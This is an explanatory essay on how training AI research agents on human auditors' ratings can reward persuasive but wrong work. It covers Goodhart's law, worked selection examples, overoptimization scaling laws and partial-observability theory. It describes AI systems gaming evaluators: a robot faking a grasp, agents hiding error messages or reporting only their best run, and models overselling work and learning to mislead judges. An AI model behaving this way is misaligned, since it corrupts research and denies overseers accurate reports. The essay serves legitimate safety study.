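# Optimizing AI research outputs for auditor approval rather than correctness

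## Training AI researchers on auditors' ratings

AI systems now carry out parts of scientific research, especially research on AI itself. They write code, run experiments, and draft papers and safety assessments. To improve such a system, a developer needs to know which outputs were good, but there is no automatic test for much of this research. So human auditors examine and rate the outputs, and the developer uses their ratings as the reward in training. The method is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned language models into chat assistants.

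Training on auditors' ratings pushes the system towards whatever auditors approve. This does no harm as long as auditors approve only correct work, meaning work whose claims are true and whose methods support them. But if auditors regularly approve some kind of wrong output, training makes that kind of output more common. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system having a hidden plan.

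### One paper's path through the loop

Suppose a research agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, is asked to make a language model deceive its users less. It devises a training method, applies it to a small model, and asks that model 200 questions before and after training. The measured share of deceptive answers falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. The agent writes a paper with code and a figure. The paper's conclusion is wrong because the agent's scoring script counts an answer as deceptive when it contains certain phrases, and the method has mostly taught the model to avoid those phrases.

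Careful reading takes hours, so auditors see only a sample of outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) applied the approach to Atari games and simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Suppose the deception paper is in the sample. The auditor spends an afternoon on it, reruns the code, finds that the figure matches the data and skims some answers. The auditor then approves the paper, which is a missed error if the paper is wrong.

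The developer records each auditor's verdict as a number, such as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. In many set-ups, auditors instead choose the better of two outputs, and the developer fits scores to these comparisons. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the auditors' ratings, and uses its predictions as a proxy reward for outputs that no auditor saw. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, took about 50,000 human comparisons and about 300,000 training episodes.

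A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights to make the choices that preceded a high reward more probable. It applies the reward to the whole output, so it reinforces the tidy experimental design along with the phrase-counting script, the confident abstract and the omission of any paragraph on how the script might fail. The reward of 1 contains no information about which of these the auditor liked and which the auditor never noticed.

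The changed agent then writes the next batch of papers, and slightly more of them score deception by counting phrases. This is online training if the developer keeps updating the agent on outputs from its actual work. The reward model still reflects ratings of the earlier batch, so its predictions become less reliable as the papers change. Leike warns that training can shift the system's outputs faster than the developer updates the reward model.

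A single rating changes the agent very little. Over thousands of rounds, training discourages errors that only one tired auditor would miss, because they receive a low reward on average. But an output with a flaw that most auditors miss, called a persuasive error, receives a high reward nearly every time.

### Correctness, the rating and the proxy reward

It helps to give the quantities in the loop separate names. For a research output *y*, let *C*(*y*) be its correctness, *A*(*y*) the auditor's rating and *R*(*y*) the reward model's score, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm raises *R*. The developer wants *C*. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes the usual predicament: the ground truth exists somewhere, developers rarely get to see it, and they build proxies for it. The total error of the reward splits into two parts:

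$$R(y)-C(y)=[R(y)-A(y)]+[A(y)-C(y)]$$

For the deception paper, *C* is 0 and *A* is 1. If the reward model scores it at 0.9, the total error is 0.9, made up of −0.1 from the reward model and 1 from the auditor. Because the reward model closely matches the auditor's rating, it reproduces most of the auditor's error.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law applies to both parts of the error, in different ways.

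Between *R* and *A*, the measure is the reward model's score. The reward model has seen a limited number of ratings, and training favors outputs that score well, including ones it wrongly predicts auditors would approve. For example, if auditors have tended to approve papers with many comparison tables, the agent may fill its papers with tables that an auditor would find pointless. The developer can detect this by sending high-scoring outputs to auditors, and can then retrain the reward model on their ratings.

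Between *A* and *C*, the measure is the auditor's approval. Auditors have limited time and rely on signs of quality such as clean code, figures that match the data and a careful tone. In papers by human researchers, those signs may correlate reasonably well with correctness. Training rewards the signs whether or not the work is correct. Fresh ratings from the same auditors will not reveal the problem because they contain the same mistake, and a more accurate reward model reproduces that mistake more accurately. Detecting it requires a measure closer to correctness, such as a slow, careful expert audit or a failed replication.

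The developer can see *R* rising on a chart but can't tell from it whether *C* is rising too. Over-optimization means continuing to train after higher scores stop bringing more correct work. Leike concedes that optimizing any proxy metric for alignment research can end in work that looks compelling and is fundamentally flawed, but adds that such metrics may stay useful to optimize for a while. Both claims seem right, though Goodhart's law doesn't specify how long a metric will stay useful.

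*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early paper on reward modelling, states as its first assumption that machines can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy. It supports this with the success of image classifiers, which learned the fuzzy difference between cats and dogs from enough labelled data. That evidence comes from a task that people label correctly. With enough data, a learner averages out random mistakes in its labels, but it learns the mistakes that most labellers share.

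### Two early warnings

The gap between rating and correctness appeared in the first experiments. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray on joint work with DeepMind, describes a short version of the loop. A person watches two video clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one, the system fits a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the robot on that function. The person then compares more clips, selected where the system's predictions are least certain. Around 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to train a robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code.

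Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators saw a flat image and couldn't reliably tell how far away things were. The team fixed this particular case by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. OpenAI concluded at the time that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

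Two things about the robot hand also apply to research. The robot needed no concept of an evaluator, because poses that earned approval simply became more frequent. The fix worked because somebody could tell that the hand was empty, but nobody can check the deception paper by glancing at it from another angle.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) considers the problem in AI scientists rather than robots. She imagines a company that trains a single "scientist model" to do remote research work at a computer. The model first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer, and finally trains by reinforcement learning on human judgements and other scores across many tasks. The company then uses copies of the model for real research and development and keeps training it on their performance, so the scenario is an early description of online training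 for AI researchers.

Her argument rests on evaluators' systematic errors. When evaluators hold a false belief and the model has better information, it earns more reward by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. Her example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would earn more reward by keeping quiet if it had worked out heliocentrism. Milder cases are more common, such as putting effort into the parts of a job that evaluators can see at the expense of the parts they can't. She expects better evaluators, demands for explanations and penalties for discovered bad behaviour to remove most everyday problems, but they also shift the incentive to whatever the improved evaluators still miss. At best, honesty would earn as much reward as looking good, and only if training contained no situation where the model could gain by misleading people.

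Cotra goes on to argue that such a system would eventually try to seize power, though she calls her exact scenario very unlikely. That conclusion assumes a model that understands its own training and plans around it. The claim about research quality assumes only that the ratings contain systematic errors and that training optimizes for the ratings, errors included. Milder behaviour of the sort she described has since appeared. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and make sloppy output look good, mostly on larger and harder tasks. These observations alone do not establish that human ratings are the cause.

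### Why the loop might still work

The everyday argument for the loop is that judging work takes far less effort than doing it. Leike gives the example of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate review committees agree on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, which is more than they would by chance. This agreement doesn't prove that the committees are right, because both may be impressed by the same things whether or not the paper is good. Leike leaves open whether the accepted papers advance knowledge. He also gives nutritional supplements as an example of a market where judging fails, since buyers cannot measure what is in the bottle and many poor products are sold.

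In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano gives a more exact argument that continued training corrects errors as they appear. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. A developer in that situation does not need to foresee difficult cases. When the kind of work changes, the system does badly until the developer trains it on the new cases, but this does little harm because each bad decision matters little.

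The formal version compares the system with an ideal, aligned one over *T* decisions. Let *ρ* be the largest loss a single decision can cause and *k* the number of decisions made before retraining catches up. The goal is to keep the total shortfall within a constant multiple of *ρk*√*T*. If *T* grows fourfold, this bound only doubles, so the permitted shortfall per decision halves. Christiano writes the total shortfall as a sum with one term per decision. Each term is the value of the aligned system's choice minus the value of the actual choice, assuming every later decision is aligned. Training on unbiased estimates of those values then reduces the sum. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this form for convex problems, where gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Neural networks are not convex, so for them he relies on heuristic reasons and on experiments that looked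 consistent with the theory.

The proof assumes a perfect objective, which Christiano says no one can compute, partly because the facts that settle a decision may take years to arrive. If auditors' ratings replace that objective, the same reasoning bounds the shortfall in ratings, not in correctness. If auditors overrate phrase-counting papers by the same amount every time, retraining on their ratings won't correct the error, and the loss in correctness can grow in proportion to *T* instead of √*T*. Christiano set up the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, so this limit does not refute his argument. He also acknowledges that a low-stakes world can go badly wrong through many small steps that people do not understand.

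Some research outputs don't meet the low-stakes condition anyway. A mistaken paper about a small model wastes a few weeks, but a mistaken safety assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Joshua Clymer argues that auditors can start without correct beliefs, as long as they can recognise and reward effective steps that an agent takes to improve its own beliefs. He is answering the objection that people who cannot do the research themselves will train an AI system to repeat their confusions. In the deception example, an auditor with no idea whether the method works could still reward the agent for checking its script against hand-labelled answers. Clymer would choose training questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as the effect of student-loan policy on university enrolment. He would also test the trained agents by withholding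 the research of recent years and seeing how much of it they rediscover.

Clymer's proposal requires less knowledge than Christiano's. Christiano's argument needs feedback that is right on average about how good a decision was, whereas Clymer's needs feedback that is right about whether a step brought the agent closer to the truth. Clymer's also needs the agent's good habits to carry over from work that people can grade to work that they can't. He accepts that the plan fails if the system aims at approval itself. Even if it doesn't, a research step can look rigorous without testing anything, because a check whose outcome was never in doubt reads much like one that might have refuted the paper.

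### Crisp and fuzzy research tasks

How far auditors can meet either requirement depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which are two ends of a range. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

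Fuzziness alone does not spoil a rating. Hardly anyone can specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, and hardly anyone gets it wrong. Trouble starts with what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On these, the group at the UK's AI Security Institute argues, human approval does not indicate correctness. A single paper can contain the whole range, as the deception paper does:

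| Question about the deception paper | Kind of task | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run and reproduce the figure? | Crisp | Rerun it |
| Is this particular answer deceptive? | Fuzzy, often easy to supervise | Read the answer and check the facts |
| Do the 200 questions cover the situations that matter? | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Compare them with other tests, then guess |
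| Would the method work on a much more capable model? | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Weigh indirect evidence |

An auditor who has one afternoon will probably answer the first question, spot-check the second and form an impression of the other two, but the rating is a single number covering all four.

One response is to shift research from fuzzy tasks towards crisp ones, where progress is easier to measure. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's work on human oversight focused on them for much of 2025. He still thinks automated research can go far, because several parts of the field now have metrics to improve. For example, studies of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one measure the fraction of the performance gap between them that a method closes. In other areas, he suggests that researchers could write a scoring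 rubric, let the agents optimize against it, and refine it until it is hard to game. For research taste, the sense of which questions are worth working on, he would have agents try many things, filter the findings and replicate the interesting ones.

A reader's reply beneath the essay points out a weakness in this plan. An agent that writes a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag, and these are spread through the work rather than confined to a part that someone could inspect separately. Bowkis and colleagues say the same of automated safety testing, where an agent decides which behaviours to look for and how to read each transcript. The phrase-counting script was one such decision, and the code containing it ran without errors and produced exactly the figure in the paper.

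## Working out what the ratings will select for

Whether the agent keeps counting phrases depends on how often auditors approve its papers that do this compared with its other work. A little algebra turns this comparison into a prediction.

Sort the agent's outputs into kinds. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of outputs that belong to kind *i*, and *a*ᵢ the auditors' approval rate for that kind. In the simplest version, training multiplies each share by its approval rate and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1 again:

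$$x_i'=\frac{x_i\,a_i}{\bar a},\qquad \bar a=\sum_j x_j\,a_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ′ is the share in the next round and *ā* is the approval rate over all outputs. The share of a kind of output grows if auditors approve it more often than average, and shrinks if they approve it less often. The formula has no separate term for correctness, which affects the share only through its effect on approval.

Biologists call this kind of rule replicator dynamics and use it to describe natural selection, with reproductive success in place of approval. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related rule for GRPO, a training algorithm that has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

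### Youden's J and its threshold

Suppose for now that there are only two kinds of output, correct and wrong. Youden's J is the difference between their approval rates:

$$J=a_{\text{correct}}-a_{\text{wrong}}$$

An auditor who approves 80 per cent of correct outputs and 27 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.53. A perfect auditor has a J of 1, and one who tosses a coin has a J of 0. If J is negative, the auditor approves a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones.

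If *c* is the share of correct outputs, the overall approval rate equals *a*(correct) − (1 − *c*)*J*. When *J* is positive, correct outputs therefore have an above-average approval rate and *c* grows, while a negative *J* makes *c* shrink.

Rad and colleagues reach the same threshold for GRPO. Let *p* be the share of wrong answers to a question, *η* the learning rate and *σ*(*p*) the standard deviation of the rewards. In its simplest form, their equation for how *p* changes over time is

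$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives both correct and wrong answers, so the sign of J determines the direction. With fixed error rates, wrong answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. At exactly 0, the model drifts without systematic improvement. The size of J affects only the speed, so reward errors that leave J above 0 slow learning without changing the outcome. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

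To test this, the team trained a small language model to write Python programs and flipped the verdicts of the automatic tests at chosen rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8 per cent of held-out problems at the first attempt. Training raised that success rate to 20.8 per cent with accurate verdicts and to 18.6 per cent at a J of 0.7. At a J of 0 the rate barely changed, ending at 13.4 per cent, and at −0.1 it fell to 0.16 per cent. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, too short to tell whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one.

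Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the same theory, this penalty replaces the two extremes with a stable mixture. The mixture contains fewer wrong answers than the original model gave if J is positive, and more if J is negative. The penalty therefore limits the damage from a misleading reward but does not prevent it.

All of this assumes fixed error rates. The experiment flipped verdicts at random, so every wrong program was equally likely to be approved, however it looked. Auditors who approve neat figures and overlook scoring scripts will approve some kinds of wrong work more often than others.

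### Why training can exploit only systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifiers, the programs and models that check outputs automatically. They conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on another property of the output or question, such as the output's format or a keyword. The survey covers few human judgements, but the distinction applies equally to auditors.

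With random errors, the expected rating of an output *y* is

$$\mathbb{E}[A(y)]=m+J\,C(y)$$

where *m* is the rate of missed errors and *C*(*y*) is 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work. Every wrong paper has the same expected rating, *m*. The agent can change the figures, the tone or the scoring method of a wrong paper, and its expected rating stays at *m* until the paper becomes correct. An algorithm that compares outputs with each other also cancels *m*, because *m* adds equally to every rating. What remains is a weaker signal that still points towards correct work.

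Two auditors who approve correct papers equally often and each approve 20 per cent of wrong ones have the same J, but they can select for different things. One auditor might be tired and approve a random fifth of the wrong papers, so that no kind of error is more likely to pass than another. The other might catch every error except those in scoring scripts, which account for a fifth of the wrong papers. Papers with flawed scoring scripts would then pass every time, and training could reinforce that flaw.

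Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable if the model can produce the property often enough for training to pick it up. The error isn't exploitable if the model is too weak to produce the property or has no control over it, as when a checker errs only on certain questions and the developer chooses the questions. That second protection is probably weaker for a research agent that chooses its own topics, because it can drift towards topics that auditors are bad at judging.

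*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which exploitable missed errors could stall or reverse learning. The initial error rate did not predict which would happen. The survey adopts this paper's definitions.

### An example with three kinds of output

The following original example, which uses invented numbers, shows how a good J can turn bad during training. At the start, 50 per cent of an agent's outputs are correct, 45 per cent are plainly wrong and 5 per cent are persuasively wrong. Auditors approve 80 per cent of the correct outputs, 20 per cent of the plainly wrong ones and 90 per cent of the persuasively wrong ones. Persuasive errors can plausibly win approval more often than correct work because correct papers often contain awkward results and caveats. Each round of training multiplies each type's share of outputs by its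 approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent.

| Round | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Overall approval | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 53.5% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 74.8% | 16.8% | 8.4% | 70.7% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 4.8% | 10.7% | 78.2% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 86.5% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 80.5% | −0.04 |
| 10 | 75.5% | 0.0% | 24.5% | 82.5% | −0.10 |
| 20 | 48.7% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 85.1% | −0.10 |

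Over the first three rounds of training, the share of correct work rises from 50 per cent to 86.5 per cent as the plain errors disappear. It then declines, falling below half at round 20. The auditors approve each kind of output at the same rate in round 20 as at the start, so they have not become worse.

J changes because it averages over the wrong outputs the agent currently produces. At the start, one wrong output in ten is persuasive, so auditors approve only 27 per cent of wrong work. By round 3, training has removed nearly all the plain errors, and 91 per cent of the remaining wrong outputs are persuasive. Auditors now approve 84 per cent of wrong work and 80 per cent of correct work, so J is negative and each further round makes the agent worse. This agrees with Rad and colleagues, whose equation gives the direction of learning at each moment, but a J measured before training isn't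 enough to predict where training ends.

Overall approval rises throughout. Under this rule it can't fall, because each round increases it by the variance of the approval rates across outputs divided by their mean, and a variance is never negative. A developer who watches only the approval rate would see steady progress at round 20. To notice the problem, the developer would need expert audits of current outputs, whose agreement with the auditors falls as training goes on.

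The pace of the decline depends on the ratio of persuasive to correct outputs, which starts at 0.1 and grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each round. If persuasive errors had been ten times rarer at the start, correct work would still have fallen below half at about round 40, so even a rare error can do harm if auditors prefer it to correct work.

Comparing auditors makes the limits of an initial J clearer. Each of these auditors approves 80 per cent of correct outputs and meets the same starting mixture:

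| Approval of plain errors | Approval of persuasive errors | J at the start | Correct at round 3 | Correct at round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.53 | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| 0% | 90% | 0.71 | 87.5% | 48.7% |
| 60% | 70% | 0.19 | 69.1% | 99.0% |

The auditor with the highest J catches every plain error, but this makes no difference by round 20. The auditor with the lowest J looks careless, approving most wrong work of both kinds, but never approves either kind at a higher rate than correct work. In the long run, under these rules, correct work wins only if its approval rate is higher than that of every kind of wrong output the agent produces, including the most persuasive. J doesn't show whether this condition holds, because it averages over wrong outputs.

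The example keeps approval rates fixed, but real auditors may notice that half the papers share the same flaw and start rejecting them. The agent may also get better at presenting correct work, and if that pushed the approval rate for correct papers above 90 per cent, the decline would reverse. Or the agent may stumble on new errors that are more persuasive than the old ones. Neither the formula nor the theory in *Rate or Fate?* allows for kinds of output that were absent at the start.

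The example also leaves out a reward model, any penalty for moving away from the original agent, and chance. In practice, a rare kind of output can vanish because a batch happens to contain none of it. A round also doesn't represent a fixed amount of training, so a developer could stop at the equivalent of round 3 and keep an agent whose work is 86.5 per cent correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that the theory of random errors still has no counterpart for exploitable errors under algorithms like GRPO. The arithmetic shows how a decline can follow early success, but not when one would begin in a real system.

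### The objection from noisy labels

There is strong evidence that neural networks often learn well from labels that contain many mistakes, and someone might reasonably expect the same of auditors' ratings. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Ang Lv and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions. Its score on a standard test rose from about 5 per cent to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when no rewards were reversed.

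Youden's J, the approval rate for correct answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones, shows why a model can still learn from unreliable verdicts. With 40 per cent of verdicts reversed, correct answers are approved 60 per cent of the time and wrong ones 40 per cent, so J is 0.2 and the signal still favours correct answers. With 50 per cent reversed, J is 0, and in Lv's experiment the model stopped learning.

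Training tolerates even random errors only up to a point. A different model in the same experiment collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were reversed, although its J was 0.4. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, which the survey also covers, training had a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from the original model, and random errors lowered final scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. The objection is still right about many auditors' mistakes, because those caused by fatigue, haste and misread sentences probably slow training more than they misdirect it.

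Combining several auditors' ratings does not correct mistakes that depend on what the agent writes. Suppose three auditors rate each output in the example independently and the majority decides. Voting makes the verdicts less random, but this also makes approval of persuasive errors more likely, because each auditor already tends to approve them. The approval rate becomes 89.6 per cent for correct work, 10.4 per cent for plain errors and 97.2 per cent for persuasive ones. J at the start improves from 0.53 to 0.71, but the share of correct work still falls below half, at round 29 instead of round 20.

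Another study in the survey, by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of wrong labels grew, and a correction designed for random noise did not restore it, even when the researchers supplied the true noise rates. These errors followed a pattern, but the model couldn't trigger them by changing its answers, so they are a milder case than the persuasive errors in the example.

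### The over-optimization curves of 2022

The rise and fall in the example resembles a curve that researchers measured some years earlier for a different gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how far a developer can push a model towards a high proxy reward before true quality suffers. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

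They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the optimized model *π* and the initial model *π*(init) give to the same outputs:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The divergence is 0 for an unchanged model and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Its square root, *d*, serves as the distance in the two formulas that fitted the results:

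$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

*R* is the gold model's score relative to the initial model. The first formula is for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning. In both, *α* describes the gain from optimization and *β* describes how fast that gain shrinks with distance. The constants depend on the proxy's size and training data.

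For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the formula puts the peak at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1). The team proposed the best-of-*n* formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed that it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more labels delayed or softened the decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Two language models, one five times larger than the other, peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing distance had much the same effect as stopping early.

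Gao and colleagues also show why noise alone cannot explain the decline in gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, choosing outputs with a higher proxy score still raises the expected gold score. The gain is smaller than the gain in proxy score, because selection also favors outputs whose noise happens to be high. They link this shortfall to *α*. They attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, and they link this to *β*.

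If the developer splits the same total distance into *k* stages and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each, the formula predicts an additional gain of *β d* log *k*, assuming the constants stay the same from stage to stage. The gain cannot grow without limit as *k* rises, and the paper didn't test the prediction.

The experiment measured *R* − *A*, the gap between the reward model's score and the judgement it imitates. It treated the gold model's judgement as the truth, so it had no gap between *A* and *C*. The paper names this as its main limitation and mentions labellers who choose options that only appear to match what they want. The gap between *A* and *C* is enough by itself to make correct work decline, as it does in the three-kinds example, where auditors rate each new batch themselves without a proxy.

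Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

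$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The smaller of *K* and log *M* sets the limit. A developer who raises *K* far beyond log *M* risks over-optimization, because the data can't guide the extra movement. When the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the theoretical gain by only about 41 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on *M* with up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root form fitted well even after they added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Their labels also came from a gold reward model, so the result concerns how well a proxy can learn a judgement, whether or not that judgement is good.

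### Auditors who see only part of what happened

An auditor can judge everything in a paper soundly and still approve a wrong result if the paper omits the decisive fact. For example, the agent may have run the experiment twenty times and reported only the best run, or switched off a warning that would have revealed a fault. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what training does when evaluators see only part of what happened.

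Let *s* be the full course of events, *G*(*s*) its true value and *o*(*s*) what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator cannot rate *s* directly. Instead, they form a belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*) about which events *s*′ could lie behind the observation, and rate the expected value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same observation, ordinary training on human comparisons favours the behaviour with the highest average *G*(obs), which is how good the events look. This holds even with unlimited comparisons.

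Evaluators can be wrong in two directions, so there are two error measures:

$$E^{+}(s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^{-}(s)=\max\big(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

*E*⁺ is the amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work, and *E*⁻ the amount by which they underestimate it. The two failures are defined by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the agent's work looks better than the best behaviour would, and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average.
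- **Overjustification** means that the agent's work is truly worse than the best behaviour, and the evaluator underestimates it by less on average. The agent has given up real value to make its work easier to appreciate.

The paper illustrates the harm of overjustification with a doctoral student who meets their supervisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps. If they spend the full hour on last week's work, the supervisor is better informed but the research suffers. A research agent would do the same by running a dozen checks whose results it already knows, because auditors like to see them, instead of using the computing time for a test that might fail.

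The central theorem is that if the best-looking behaviour isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then the best-looking behaviour shows at least one of the two failures. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises average *G*(obs) and lowers average *G*, so the difference between them grows. That difference equals overestimation (*E*⁺) minus underestimation (*E*⁻), so either overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation with a higher *G*(obs) meets the definition of one failure, and a fall in underestimation with a lower *G* meets the definition of the other.

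The paper illustrates both with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. In one case, the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. When the log doesn't mention the package, the evaluator must guess whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install it. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide its errors. In the other case, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator doubts that silence means success, training teaches the agent to print the long log. In simulations, the switch between behaviours came almost exactly where the theory predicted.

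More suspicion is not a complete remedy, because auditors who distrust a log with no reported failures reward agents that pad their reports, while trusting such a log rewards agents that hide failures. An auditor who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves would avoid both problems by discounting a clean log by the right amount. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, and training makes it even harder to achieve because it changes the agent's behaviour after the auditor has formed an opinion of it.

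A developer could instead build the evaluator's limited view into the reward model, so that it accounts for what the evaluator could see when inferring what they value. In four small simulations where ordinary training failed, this produced the truly best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method needs an accurate account of the evaluator's beliefs, but Lang and colleagues prove that small errors do little harm if a perfect account would have been enough to recover the evaluator's true values.

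Ratings sometimes can't distinguish between behaviors that the auditor would value differently. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The ratings can therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and a reward model that gives a large bonus for suppressing errors may fit every rating the evaluator would ever give. The same problem arises when an agent can present the best of twenty runs as a single planned experiment. If the resulting paper is identical to one from an experiment that really was planned and run once, the reward model can't learn from any number of ratings which history the auditor would have preferred.

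## Recognising persuasive errors in models trained on human approval

The arithmetic above shows how wrong work can spread when auditors prefer it, but not whether real models learn to produce such work. To test that, researchers need outputs they can check without relying on the human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with answer keys. They trained language models on substitutes for human approval, had people judge outputs from before and after the training, and compared the verdicts with the keys. People approved more of the trained models' outputs, although hardly more were correct. A later critique found serious faults in the training set-up that change what the result means.

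### An experiment with answer keys

In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

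Wen and colleagues took two openly available models with seven billion parameters each, trained them to imitate good answers and programs, then trained them by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of answer and argument, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one.

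The team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study had often checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the team gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation between true correctness and human verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

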